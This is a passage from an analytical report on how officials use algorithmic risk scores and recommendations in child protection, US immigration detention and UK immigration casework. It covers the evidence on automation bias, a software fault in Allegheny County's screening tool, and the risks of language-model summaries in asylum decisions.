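An official who knows things the tool doesn't can sometimes supply the missing judgment about who would benefit. The best evidence for this comes from a child-protection agency in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a 17-month trial, covering 4,681 children, that randomised whether the team could see a risk score for the family. The score ranged from 1 to 20 and summarised the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. For a child who scored 20, that chance was 48%. The tool mainly used the family's history with the agency and did not use the current allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

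Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.068), but six pre-specified hospital measures all moved in the same direction, and an index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool.

The teams chose differently among children with similar scores but, surprisingly, did not investigate children with high scores more often than before. Investigators found injuries more often in the children they visited, and the children whom the teams did not investigate later came to less harm. The teams' notes contained more about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers time searching old files, so they could consider whether another investigation would help the child now. Some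 families with high scores had been investigated only months earlier, so another visit might add little. The trial can't rule out that any visible number would have prompted a more careful discussion.

The law didn't allow a trial in which the agency followed the score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how that would have turned out, under assumptions that favour the algorithm. Workers who had the score did slightly better than the score alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. In their abstract, Grimon and Mills write that the combination would outperform automation, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

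A second trial gives some reason to follow the score more closely. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether supervisors saw a score in 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw it arranged more foster care and services for the highest-risk children, with little change for the rest, and reports of maltreatment fell afterwards. Fewer reports don't necessarily mean that children are safer, though. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in repeat reports in Colorado even as hospital visits fell, and they consider such reports a noisy measure of how children are doing.

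These trials compare a tool with what officials would otherwise have done, which matters because unaided officials make serious mistakes. In Colorado, among children with the top risk score of 20 who were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team couldn't see the score, and about 0.1 above when it could. Teams without the score also investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. This gap largely closed when teams had the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is uncertain.

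Records from elsewhere support the same case less directly. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that false positives and false negatives both fell after Allegheny County introduced its screening tool. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a Californian comparison between a model and the risk form that caseworkers fill in. Of the children the model ranked highest risk, 74.9% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group picked with the form. This is good evidence that the model predicts better than the form, but it does not establish whether the children the model picked would gain more from an investigation.

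### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) draw a much harsher conclusion in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Predictive optimization is their term for software that uses machine learning to predict an individual's future so that an institution can make decisions about that person. They examined eight prominent applications and argue that the same objections apply to all of them. The first is that predicting an outcome is different from knowing how to change it. They also object that the measured target differs from the real goal, that the training data don't match the people the tool is used on, and that individual futures are hard to predict. Their remaining objections are unequal performance across groups, poor means of contesting decisions, and the incentive to game the score. Because redesigning the software rarely fixes these problems, they want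 developers to have to justify a tool before anyone deploys it.

The first objection is strongest when a prediction fixes the choice of action in advance. If a court predicts who will miss a hearing and detains those people, it never finds out whether a text message or a bus fare would have brought them in. UWV had a milder version of this problem, because it knew fairly well who was at risk but had little idea what would help them.

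Defenders of these tools can answer that officials make predictions too. A social worker who dismisses a report is predicting that the child is safe, often after a hurried look at the file, and nobody can test that judgment on a hundred thousand old cases. Most of the other objections also apply to people, who may pursue the wrong goal or treat groups differently. That is a good reason to compare tools with real offices rather than with an ideal. But the burden of proof remains on the tools' defenders, because a flawed tool repeats the same mistake across every case, while the mistakes of a hundred social workers differ and partly cancel out.

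The child-protection trials are another possible reply, since they found benefits from the kind of score that Wang and colleagues criticise. But the workers in Colorado used the score as background and did not rank families by it, so the results are much stronger evidence for giving officials a prediction than for using it to decide who comes first. Wang and colleagues' objection is also weaker where checking a case is itself the remedy, as with benefit claims.

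Agencies could instead train tools to estimate an action's effect on each person, and rank people by how much they stand to gain. This would answer the first objection, but it takes far more evidence than predicting risk. A risk model can learn from any past case with a known outcome, while a model of effects needs similar people who did and did not get the action, preferably assigned at random, and enough of them to show how the effect varies. The Colorado trial followed 4,681 children and still left the average effect on injuries uncertain. Estimating it reliably for each kind of family would take many times that number.

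## Do officials notice when a recommendation is wrong?

Agencies often answer criticism of a recommender system by saying that an official can overrule it. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave that answer about its child-welfare hotline's risk scores in the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). The power to overrule protects families only if officials can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. The hotline is an unusually good test of whether they can, because its staff saw wrong scores for about two and a half years because of a software fault.

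### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a recommendation despite available information that it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, in which an official fails to act because the tool raised no alarm, such as dismissing a report about a child in danger because the risk score is low. It also leads to errors of commission, in which an official acts on a false alarm, such as investigating a family because the score is high when the file shows that the danger has passed. Following a wrong score is a mistake but not automation bias if the official has no other information.

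Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is ignoring a tool's recommendations, even good ones, often after seeing it make mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on both. Time pressure and complex tasks seem to increase automation bias, while having to answer publicly for a decision reduces it. People rely less on a tool after seeing it repeat a mistake, and more if they have some control over its output.

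Most studies of automation bias involve questions that someone could settle at the time, such as what a medical scan shows. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve forecasts, such as how well a student will do on a course. An official screening a report of child neglect has to judge both what is happening in the home now and what may happen there later.

### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

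Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When a hotline screener takes a call about suspected neglect and looks up the family in the county's records, the tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

The first version of the tool used one model to predict whether the county would remove a child from home within two years, and another to predict whether someone would report the child again. Screeners saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If a child's removal score reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, but staff could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

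The tool looked up its inputs in live databases when a call came in. Some of these queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could score a family with six earlier reports as if it had none. Other mismatches arose because information about the adults in a case can change after the call, but these probably affected the scores less.

The fault created a natural experiment by accidentally giving child-protection staff false scores, which researchers could not ethically do on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that screeners saw with those the model later produced from corrected inputs. Their data ran from January 2015 to December 2017, covering 19 months before the launch and 17 months after it. They left out calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals (reports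 to the hotline).

Screeners used the tool. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, but it chose different ones. It investigated 71% of cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, up from 58% before the launch.

| What screeners saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label shown by mistake | 57% |
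| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Among cases with the same displayed score, screeners investigated about twice the share of cases whose scores were too low as of other cases, so they were not simply following the number. The outcomes also supported their choices. In the 11-to-15 range, the county accepted the family for services after more than half of the investigations of cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

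### What a closer analysis found

The same researchers later examined the episode with a stronger method. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a second paper with that main title, used regression models to compare cases with similar correct scores, allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Their sample had 10,946 referrals from after the launch. More than half of the displayed scores were too low, about a quarter were too high, and fewer than a quarter were exactly right, though many of the wrong ones were close. The mandatory label suffered badly:

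| | Label shown | Label not shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for the label | 891 | 1,958 | 2,849 |
| Correct score did not call for it | 41 | 8,056 | 8,097 |
| Total | 932 | 10,014 | 10,946 |

The label was missing from 69% of the cases that should have had it, but only 41 cases had it by mistake. As noted earlier, screeners investigated 57% of these wrongly labelled cases, against 66% of all labelled cases. With only 41 cases, the 57% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the difference is weak evidence that screeners noticed when the label was wrong.

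The regression suggests a slight automation bias. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for a case with an inflated score and a mistaken label as for a comparable case with a correct score (p = 0.02, which missed the researchers' 1% threshold). Investigations of the mislabelled cases were also less likely to lead to services. Staff may have investigated more of these cases because closing a labelled case required a supervisor's approval, which made it harder to disagree with the label.

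The evidence on scores that were too low is much stronger. Screeners investigated these cases more often than correctly scored cases with the same true score, and the investigations more often led to services. But the errors were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from the features of a case, and they think cases with understated scores may have been more serious than even the corrected scores indicated.

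A screener who never looked at the score would also have investigated the more serious cases more often. The results show that screeners didn't follow the scores blindly, but not that they recognised particular scores as wrong. The results also don't show how many more children the county would have investigated if the scores had been right. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault.

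The large rise in investigations of the highest-risk cases is also puzzling, because most of those cases had lost their label. Part of the reason may be that many still had fairly high scores. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the tool led screeners to pay more attention to a family's history in general. If so, the tool may have improved some decisions even when its score was wrong.

### Why screeners could correct the scores

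De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners could still look up a family's original records in the county's data system. The zeros affected only the model's inputs. Screeners also knew what the caller had said, which the first version of the tool did not use. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a family from its records.

Access to records may explain why these screeners did better than people in laboratory studies. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describes an online experiment in which people saw risk scores for criminal defendants. The participants, who lacked a screener's experience and had no county database to consult, predicted less accurately than the tool alone and could not judge how accurate they or the tool had been.

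Cheng and Chouldechova also tested whether experience made a difference at the Allegheny hotline. They divided 76 screeners into 11 seniors who had worked there before the tool was introduced, 16 juniors who had joined later and 49 temporary staff. Juniors followed the score slightly more closely than seniors. In otherwise similar cases, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points if a junior handled the call and 0.8 if a senior did. From the lowest score to the highest, the chance rose by 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors.

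When the score was too low, however, the three groups corrected for it about equally. In cases without the mandatory label, each group was around 14 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the same displayed score was correct. This suggests that access to the records matters more than having learned the job without the tool. But the juniors worked in an office with experienced colleagues who still knew how to manage without a score, and an office that loses all of those colleagues may do worse.

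Screeners corrected much less for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. Across all cases, they were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low, but only about 4 points less likely when it was too high. A screener can dispute a low score by pointing to an earlier report in the file, but disputing a high score means showing that a danger is absent, which is harder. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may also worry more about missing a child at risk than about investigating a family needlessly.

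Judges in Maryland erred in the other direction, according to a study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues of cases in which people had miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Perhaps officials mostly correct errors that conflict with their own inclinations. If so, their overrides would be useful, but a poor safeguard against errors that match those inclinations.

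### Correcting a case without finding the fault

Allegheny's screeners corrected many individual cases, but according to Cheng and Chouldechova, they were unaware of the fault that made the scores wrong. It lasted until 1 February 2019. The hotline handled about 1,000 neglect referrals a month, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), so it handled roughly 30,000 while the fault lasted. Families could not have reported the fault, because the county doesn't tell them their scores.

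A screener sees one case at a time. If a caller describes something alarming and the score is 6, the obvious explanation is that the score doesn't take the allegation into account. That explanation was often correct, but it also fitted the cases in which the tool had processed a family's history as zeros. Staff also overrode the tool routinely, following only 61% of its mandatory labels from December 2016 to late November 2018. With that many overrides, mostly for reasons unrelated to software, nobody will notice a few more caused by bad data.

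Screeners might have noticed the faulty inputs if the tool had displayed them, since a zero would look odd for a family they knew well. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that screeners might then have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records, which allowed them to correct the scores.

The county dealt much faster with a problem that staff could see. At launch, the tool gave no score if none of the children in a referral had an earlier county record, even if their parents had a long history. This left out many newborns and infants, the age group with the highest rates of maltreatment. The county judged the rule too restrictive and changed it after four months.

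Neither Fogliato and colleagues nor the Associated Press explains how the county eventually found the zeros. Fogliato and colleagues credit the county with the discovery and praise its openness about the fault. The county confirmed to the Associated Press that, for more than two years, staff had sometimes seen wrong scores.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) reports that the county used the first version until November 2018 and then replaced it. While rebuilding the model, the developers dropped benefit records and most mental-health data because the live versions no longer matched the data behind the original model. This work may also have exposed the zeros, since the repair came about two months after the replacement, but the dates don't confirm it. A routine comparison of live inputs with stored records, which was not the job of the staff answering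 calls, would probably have found the fault much sooner.

Good overall results didn't expose the fault either. A Stanford University evaluation commissioned by the county compared about 31,000 children referred before the launch with about 34,000 referred afterwards. The fault was active throughout the later period, yet the evaluation found that a larger share of the children the county investigated after the launch turned out to need further help. Apparently, a tool can improve decisions on average even when most of its scores are at least slightly wrong.

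An undetected fault can also make officials look biased. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the county investigated Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than white children with the same displayed score. The gap almost vanished once they accounted for errors in the scores, which were more often too high for white children. Fogliato and colleagues used a different model and still found a racial gap, which existed before the tool was introduced and hardly changed afterwards. They also estimate that if the tool had decided alone, the county would have investigated 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of the others, compared with 62% and 53% when screeners decided.

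Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* states that the tool is still in use and that staff weigh its score alongside their own experience.

### How officials explain a score they disagree with

Statistics on overrides don't show what officials were thinking. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) got closer by studying transcripts of real screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which had recently introduced a similar tool. The 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports of maltreatment. The county chose at random which teams could see the score. Those teams went through the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached a view before looking at the score.

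When a score agreed with a team's own view, the team said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a team questioning such a score. A wrong score that supports a wrong decision therefore gets no scrutiny, and neither error is corrected.

Teams mostly disregarded scores in the middle of the range. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a middling score didn't favor either choice. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home, which would have given a 12 a definite meaning, but the teams talked only about the score.

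When a score contradicted them, teams usually looked for something wrong with the tool. They said it put too much weight on the past or on alcohol problems, or didn't account for the family's present situation. They were partly right, because the tool did not use the new report. But they also assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, when the tool did not use criminal records. The staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

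Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate possible physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a caseworker to argue that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had set aside a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case. Across all decisions, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relation between the score and whether a team investigated.

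The teams did not resist the tool on principle and were happy to cite it when it agreed with them, so their behavior isn't quite algorithm aversion. But their explanations could still hide a software fault. When one family scored only 1, a team attributed the surprisingly low score to a lack of history. That explanation would have sounded just as sensible if the tool had been reading zeros, as in Allegheny County. The study covers one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, so other offices may behave differently.

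The transcripts come from a larger randomised trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published in 2025. According to Eiermann and colleagues' summary, caseworkers who saw the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. That fits the pattern in Allegheny County, where staff were better at resisting scores that were wrongly low than scores that were wrongly high. The separate Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills fits less well, because seeing the score did not lead teams there to investigate high-scoring children more often. In Douglas County, the order of the meeting may also have mattered, because the teams saw the score after they had made up their minds and could only use it to reconsider their decision.

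## How do default options and office rules affect whether officials disagree?

Office rules can affect how often officials disagree with a tool. These rules include the order of events in a meeting, as in Douglas County, as well as which options the tool may recommend, how much paperwork a disagreement takes and who has to approve it. The clearest evidence comes from immigration detention in the United States, where the list of possible recommendations changed abruptly.

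### A tool that stopped recommending release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) takes someone into custody, it must decide whether to hold them until their deportation case ends. In early 2013, it finished the nationwide introduction of a tool for this decision, the Risk Classification Assessment. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) describe the tool using scoring rules and training manuals they obtained through a lawsuit. It combines database records with interview answers to rate the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, each as low, medium or high. From these ratings it originally produced one of four results: release, detention with the option of release on bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which leaves the choice open. An officer then agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

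On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the list of options the tool could recommend. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that the share of people released, with or without a bond, then fell from about 10% to about 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, and officers rejected that recommendation only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule those rejections and order detention.

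Because the change was sudden, its causal effect can be estimated. Hausman used a regression discontinuity, the method from the Wisconsin school study, with a date in place of a score. People who came into custody in the last days of May 2017 should resemble those who came in a few days later, except that the new software was used in the later cases. A gradual trend, such as officers' attitudes slowly hardening, would appear as a slope on both sides of the date, while a sudden drop on the date itself points to something that happened that day.

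Besides removing one option, however, ICE changed how the tool scored the risk of absconding and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Hausman can't separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. His data also lack demographic details, so he can't tell whether the change affected some nationalities more than others. The study measures what officials decided, not whether the people they detained would have absconded or hurt anyone.

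The software also doesn't explain the whole rise in detention that year. In February 2017, the homeland security secretary had told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) examined records from ICE's New York office. Among people the tool rated a low danger to the public, supervisors overrode about 15% of its recommendations in February and almost 40% in May. Officials there were therefore turning against release before the tool changed. This doesn't undermine Hausman's estimate of the sudden drop in June, but it suggests that the new software formalised a policy that was already partly in force.

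### What happened to low-risk people in New York

In the New York records, the change is clearest for people the tool rated low on both risks. The counts come from *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), sworn evidence for a lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union.

| People rated low on both risks | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 874 | 322 |
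| Tool recommended release | 599 (69%) | 0 |
| Officials released them without bond | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Officials detained them without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

The yearly figures suggest that officials did more than follow the tool's recommendations. In 2018 and the first nine months of 2019, the tool rated 233 people low on both risks. It recommended detention for only 27 of them and left the other 206 to a supervisor. Supervisors were free to decide these cases either way, and at least 198 of the 206 people were detained without bond.

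One explanation is that officers wanted to detain people anyway. In *Punishing with Impunity*, Koulish and Evans (2021) argue that every attempt to limit detention failed because of a punitive culture among ICE officers, and that who applies the rules may matter more than the rules. The software could still have made a difference by changing what officials had to justify. Before June 2017, a supervisor who wanted to detain a low-risk person usually had to override a recommendation to release. Under "supervisor to determine", there is no recommendation to override, and Evans and Koulish note that the supervisor doesn't have to give a reason.

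Something similar had happened after the tool stopped recommending bond in February 2015. Supervisors could still set bond, but in New York they did so in one of 1,524 cases in 2016, down from 559 of 3,920 in 2014. This comparison is rougher than the one for 2017 because ICE rewrote much of the scoring at the same time to match the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities.

Judges may be harder to influence than ICE officers. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a Texas county that switched overnight to using a risk tool for bail decisions. Detention before trial fell by 8.5%, but the effect did not last beyond two months. ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to the managers who changed their tool. Hausman suggests that this lack of independence may be why they almost never rejected a recommendation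 to detain, whereas they rejected well over half of the recommendations to release while the tool still made them.

### Was the tool defective?

ICE deliberately stopped the tool from recommending release. In a statement quoted in Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018), the Department of Homeland Security said it made the change to bring the tool into line with President Trump's executive order on border security. Managers wanted more detention and got it, so the tool did what they intended.

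ICE's detention tool was defective for anyone who relied on it to base detention on risk, its declared purpose. When the law does not require ICE to detain someone, the regulations call for a case-by-case judgment of whether that person is dangerous or likely to flee. After June 2017, the tool could rate someone low on both risks but could not recommend release. The fault was in how the tool turned scores into recommendations, so testing how well the scores predicted who would flee would have missed it.

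Secrecy made the fault harder to contest. According to Evans and Koulish, neither the detained person nor the immigration judge who reviews the detention can see the risk assessment. The loss of the release option became public only in 2018, when Reuters reported it. An ICE spokesman then told Vice that the tool could still recommend bond, but in New York it had not done so in any of the 11,185 cases since 13 February 2015.

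### IPIC and the cost of saying no

Office rules can also favour one answer while leaving every option open. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which migrants its staff should deal with next and what action to consider. The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) describes the version for returns (removals from the country). A manager filters the recommendations, for example by age, nationality or location, and assigns them to a group of caseworkers. The caseworker opens a person's record and must check the department's other systems before deciding.

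To accept the recommendation, the caseworker clicks "Accept" and confirms that the main case record is up to date. To reject it, they must tick at least one reason, write an explanation and confirm. Putting a case on hold also requires a reason and an explanation. Accepted cases stay listed for five days and rejected ones for twenty, so colleagues have four times as long to find and reverse a rejection.

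According to the manual, the written explanation is meant to help find problems in the rules or the data, which is a sensible purpose. A caseworker who keeps rejecting people because the tool missed a pending appeal helps the developers by saying so. But the developers learn nothing comparable from a caseworker who accepts a bad recommendation. Asking for a short reason either way would make accepting and rejecting take similar effort and produce evidence about both kinds of decision, though it would also slow down the many cases where the tool is plainly right.

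The campaign group Privacy International argues in *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024) that this design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations. It asks what would stop officials who face heavy backlogs and targets from rubber-stamping them.

The Home Office rejects that account, according to *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection and freedom of information law. The department describes IPIC as a way to organise work that applies fixed rules and isn't trained on data. It says a member of staff reviews every recommendation that could affect a migrant. It also says that staff have no targets for how many recommendations they accept or reject, and that it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, according to the department, because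 someone still has to enter it in the main case system.

The ICO accepted this account in a dispute about whether the Home Office could withhold documents, without observing caseworkers or testing their decisions. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) argues that "design nudges" and unclear guidance leave so little human involvement that some decisions may count as solely automated, which British law restricts. It also claims that the Home Office has no clear legal basis for the tools and doesn't properly inform the people affected.

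The ICO is investigating whether these tools are lawful, and Privacy International wants it to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in them, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), still listed no outcome at the end of May 2026, and the ICO does not seem to have announced one since.

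### What an acceptance rate can show

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether officials are rubber-stamping a tool's recommendations, as critics argue, or whether the tool is good, as agencies argue. For instance, police in Spain rarely change the risk level that the VioGén system gives to victims of domestic violence, which could fit either explanation.

Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are right, *r* the share of right recommendations that officials accept, and *w* the share of wrong ones that they accept. The acceptance rate is then

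*qr* + (1 − *q*)*w*.

An agency that knows only the result can't work out the three numbers behind it. Here are three invented offices, each of which accepts 950 of 1,000 recommendations:

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, perfect officials | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor tool, officials who accept almost anything | 400 | 380 | 30 |
| Good tool, officials who catch some errors | 100 | 68 | 18 |

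To tell these offices apart, someone has to find recommendations known to be wrong and see what officials did with them. Out of 200 such recommendations, the first office would accept none, the second 190 and the third 136. Allegheny County got such a sample by accident when its tool misread families' records. The Home Office told the ICO that it checks a random sample of IPIC's data every year. That could serve the same purpose if the checkers worked out the right answer in each case and compared it with the caseworker's decision, but the Home Office didn't mention that step.

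A single acceptance rate can also hide officers' strong tendency to favor one outcome. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 95 people and release for five, and officers accept every detention but reject three of the five releases. Their acceptance rate is 97%, even though they reject most release recommendations. If the agency then removes the release option and officers accept every remaining recommendation, the rate rises to 100%. In New York, the override rate for people rated a low danger to the public dropped quickly in June 2017, once officers had no more release recommendations to reject.

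ICE had used overrides to reshape the tool before. In February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of its recommendations. Drunk driving was a common reason, because some local offices never offered bond to people with a record of it. In January 2014, headquarters changed the scoring to bring it closer to the decisions staff were already making, and told field offices to expect fewer overrides. It raised drug possession from a low-severity offence to a medium one and lowered the score needed for a medium danger rating. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE based these changes on evidence that people it had released went on to commit crimes. A tool adjusted in this way will match officials' decisions more often, whether or not those decisions are right.

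Koulish and Evans report that ICE judged the tool's effectiveness by its override rate. That gives developers a reason to make the tool copy the officials' habits it was supposed to correct. Overrides are still worth studying because a cluster may reveal a bad rule, but someone has to find out whether the official or the tool was right before changing the software.

### Workload, targets and approval

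The Home Office says it sets no targets for acceptance, but caseworkers can still feel pressure to accept recommendations if rejecting them takes longer. Suppose a caseworker has seven hours for reviews, and accepting a recommendation takes five minutes while rejecting one takes twelve. A caseworker who accepts everything finishes 84 cases, while one who rejects a quarter of them finishes 62. If a manager counts only finished cases, the more critical caseworker looks slow. IPIC's reports record which member of staff made each decision, so a manager could make that comparison, though the manual contains no instruction to do so.

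Nobody seems to have measured how much IPIC's explanation box changes decisions, but there is evidence from policing that paperwork matters. Hausman cites a study by Mummolo of the New York police, who began to require more documentation for street stops. Officers then stopped fewer people, and their searches found contraband more often, which suggests that they mostly dropped the weaker stops. Similarly, requiring a written explanation might deter caseworkers from careless rejections more than from well-founded ones. But unlike an officer who skips a stop, a caseworker who avoids the paperwork lets an enforcement action go ahead.

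Requiring a senior official to approve disagreements has a similar effect, and agencies can apply this requirement to either decision. Allegheny County's rule made it harder to close a labelled case, while one of ICE's 2015 rules made it harder to detain someone solely for abusing a visa, because the supervisor needed permission from the head of the field office. It makes sense to require the extra step for the decision that does more harm when it is wrong. If wrongly detaining someone is worse than wrongly releasing them, detention should need the explanation and the second signature, whatever the tool recommends.

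### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments should stop treating the official as the main safeguard. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. For example, the European Union restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only with "meaningful human review".

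Green's first objection is that most research finds people unable to do this oversight reliably. His second, more political objection follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed tool look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors blame a junior employee when something goes wrong. ICE gave an answer that fits this pattern when Vice asked about a tool that could no longer recommend release. Its spokesman said that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers".

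His proposal would keep the officials but require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all. The agency would also have to show evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the tool improves officials' decisions. It could use the tool only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

The evidence from child protection partly answers Green's first objection, because it suggests that officials can add something when they have their own information and time to use it. But Green's claim is about reliability, and Allegheny's screeners corrected errors unevenly and never found the fault. Their record is a better reason to test oversight in each office, as he recommends, than to assume it works.

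An imperfect review of every recommendation is still better than none if the agency would have used the tool anyway, and a defender of the Home Office might also argue this. But Green worries about tools that would never have gained approval without the promise that a person would check them.

His own remedy, public approval before launch, would miss later changes such as those ICE made to its tool. When ICE introduced it, the tool could recommend release and bond, and reformers hoped it would reduce detention, so a public review might well have approved it. ICE later removed both options, under two presidents, and in 2017 it was carrying out the policy of an elected government. The approval requirement would therefore have to cover later changes to scores, thresholds and available options. Hausman asks only that agencies make such changes openly, as they should with any other change of policy.

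## What changes when the recommendation comes from a language model?

Allegheny's screeners could correct a wrong score because they still read the family's records themselves. A language model, software trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, can take over part of that reading. Officials may then base their decisions on the model's account of a case and have fewer chances to notice a mistake in it.

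### From a score to a text

An agency can use a language model to summarise a file, to find and explain the relevant policy, or to label each of many items with a proposed action. A label such as "cancel" is a recommendation, and a summary is one in a looser sense because it selects the facts that an official should consider. If a one-page summary of a long asylum interview leaves out an arrest, it makes a refusal more likely, even though it doesn't mention refusal.

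A language model can also invent facts about a case. A faulty risk model may give a family a score of 6 instead of 14, but it can't add a brother who doesn't exist. A language model can do this because it produces wording that plausibly fits its instructions and source material, and plausible wording may be false. Developers call these inventions hallucinations. A caseworker can at least check them, in this example by asking whether there is a brother.

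Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose an applicant describes one arrest on page 6 of a transcript and another on page 31, and the summary mentions only the first. Nothing in the summary shows that the second is missing. The official would have to read the whole transcript to find out, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

The answer also depends on the wording of the instructions, known as the prompt. If one caseworker asks whether a man would be safe in his home city and another asks what dangers he would face there, they may get answers that stress different parts of the same policy note. Many systems choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. To investigate a complaint later, an agency has to keep both the prompt and the answer, because it may not be able to produce that answer again.

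Agencies usually rent the model from a technology company. When the company updates the model, the tool's behaviour can change even if the agency has changed nothing, and the agency may not be told. The agency can detect such changes by rerunning test cases with known answers. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which avoids unexpected changes but leaves the agency with an ageing model.

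### Asylum interviews and country policy

Britain's Home Office tried two such tools on asylum claims between May and December 2024. One summarised interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other was a chat assistant that found and summarised the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives these figures:

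| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Officials recorded these times themselves. The savings also leave out the work of the technical specialists who checked every interview summary before an official saw it.

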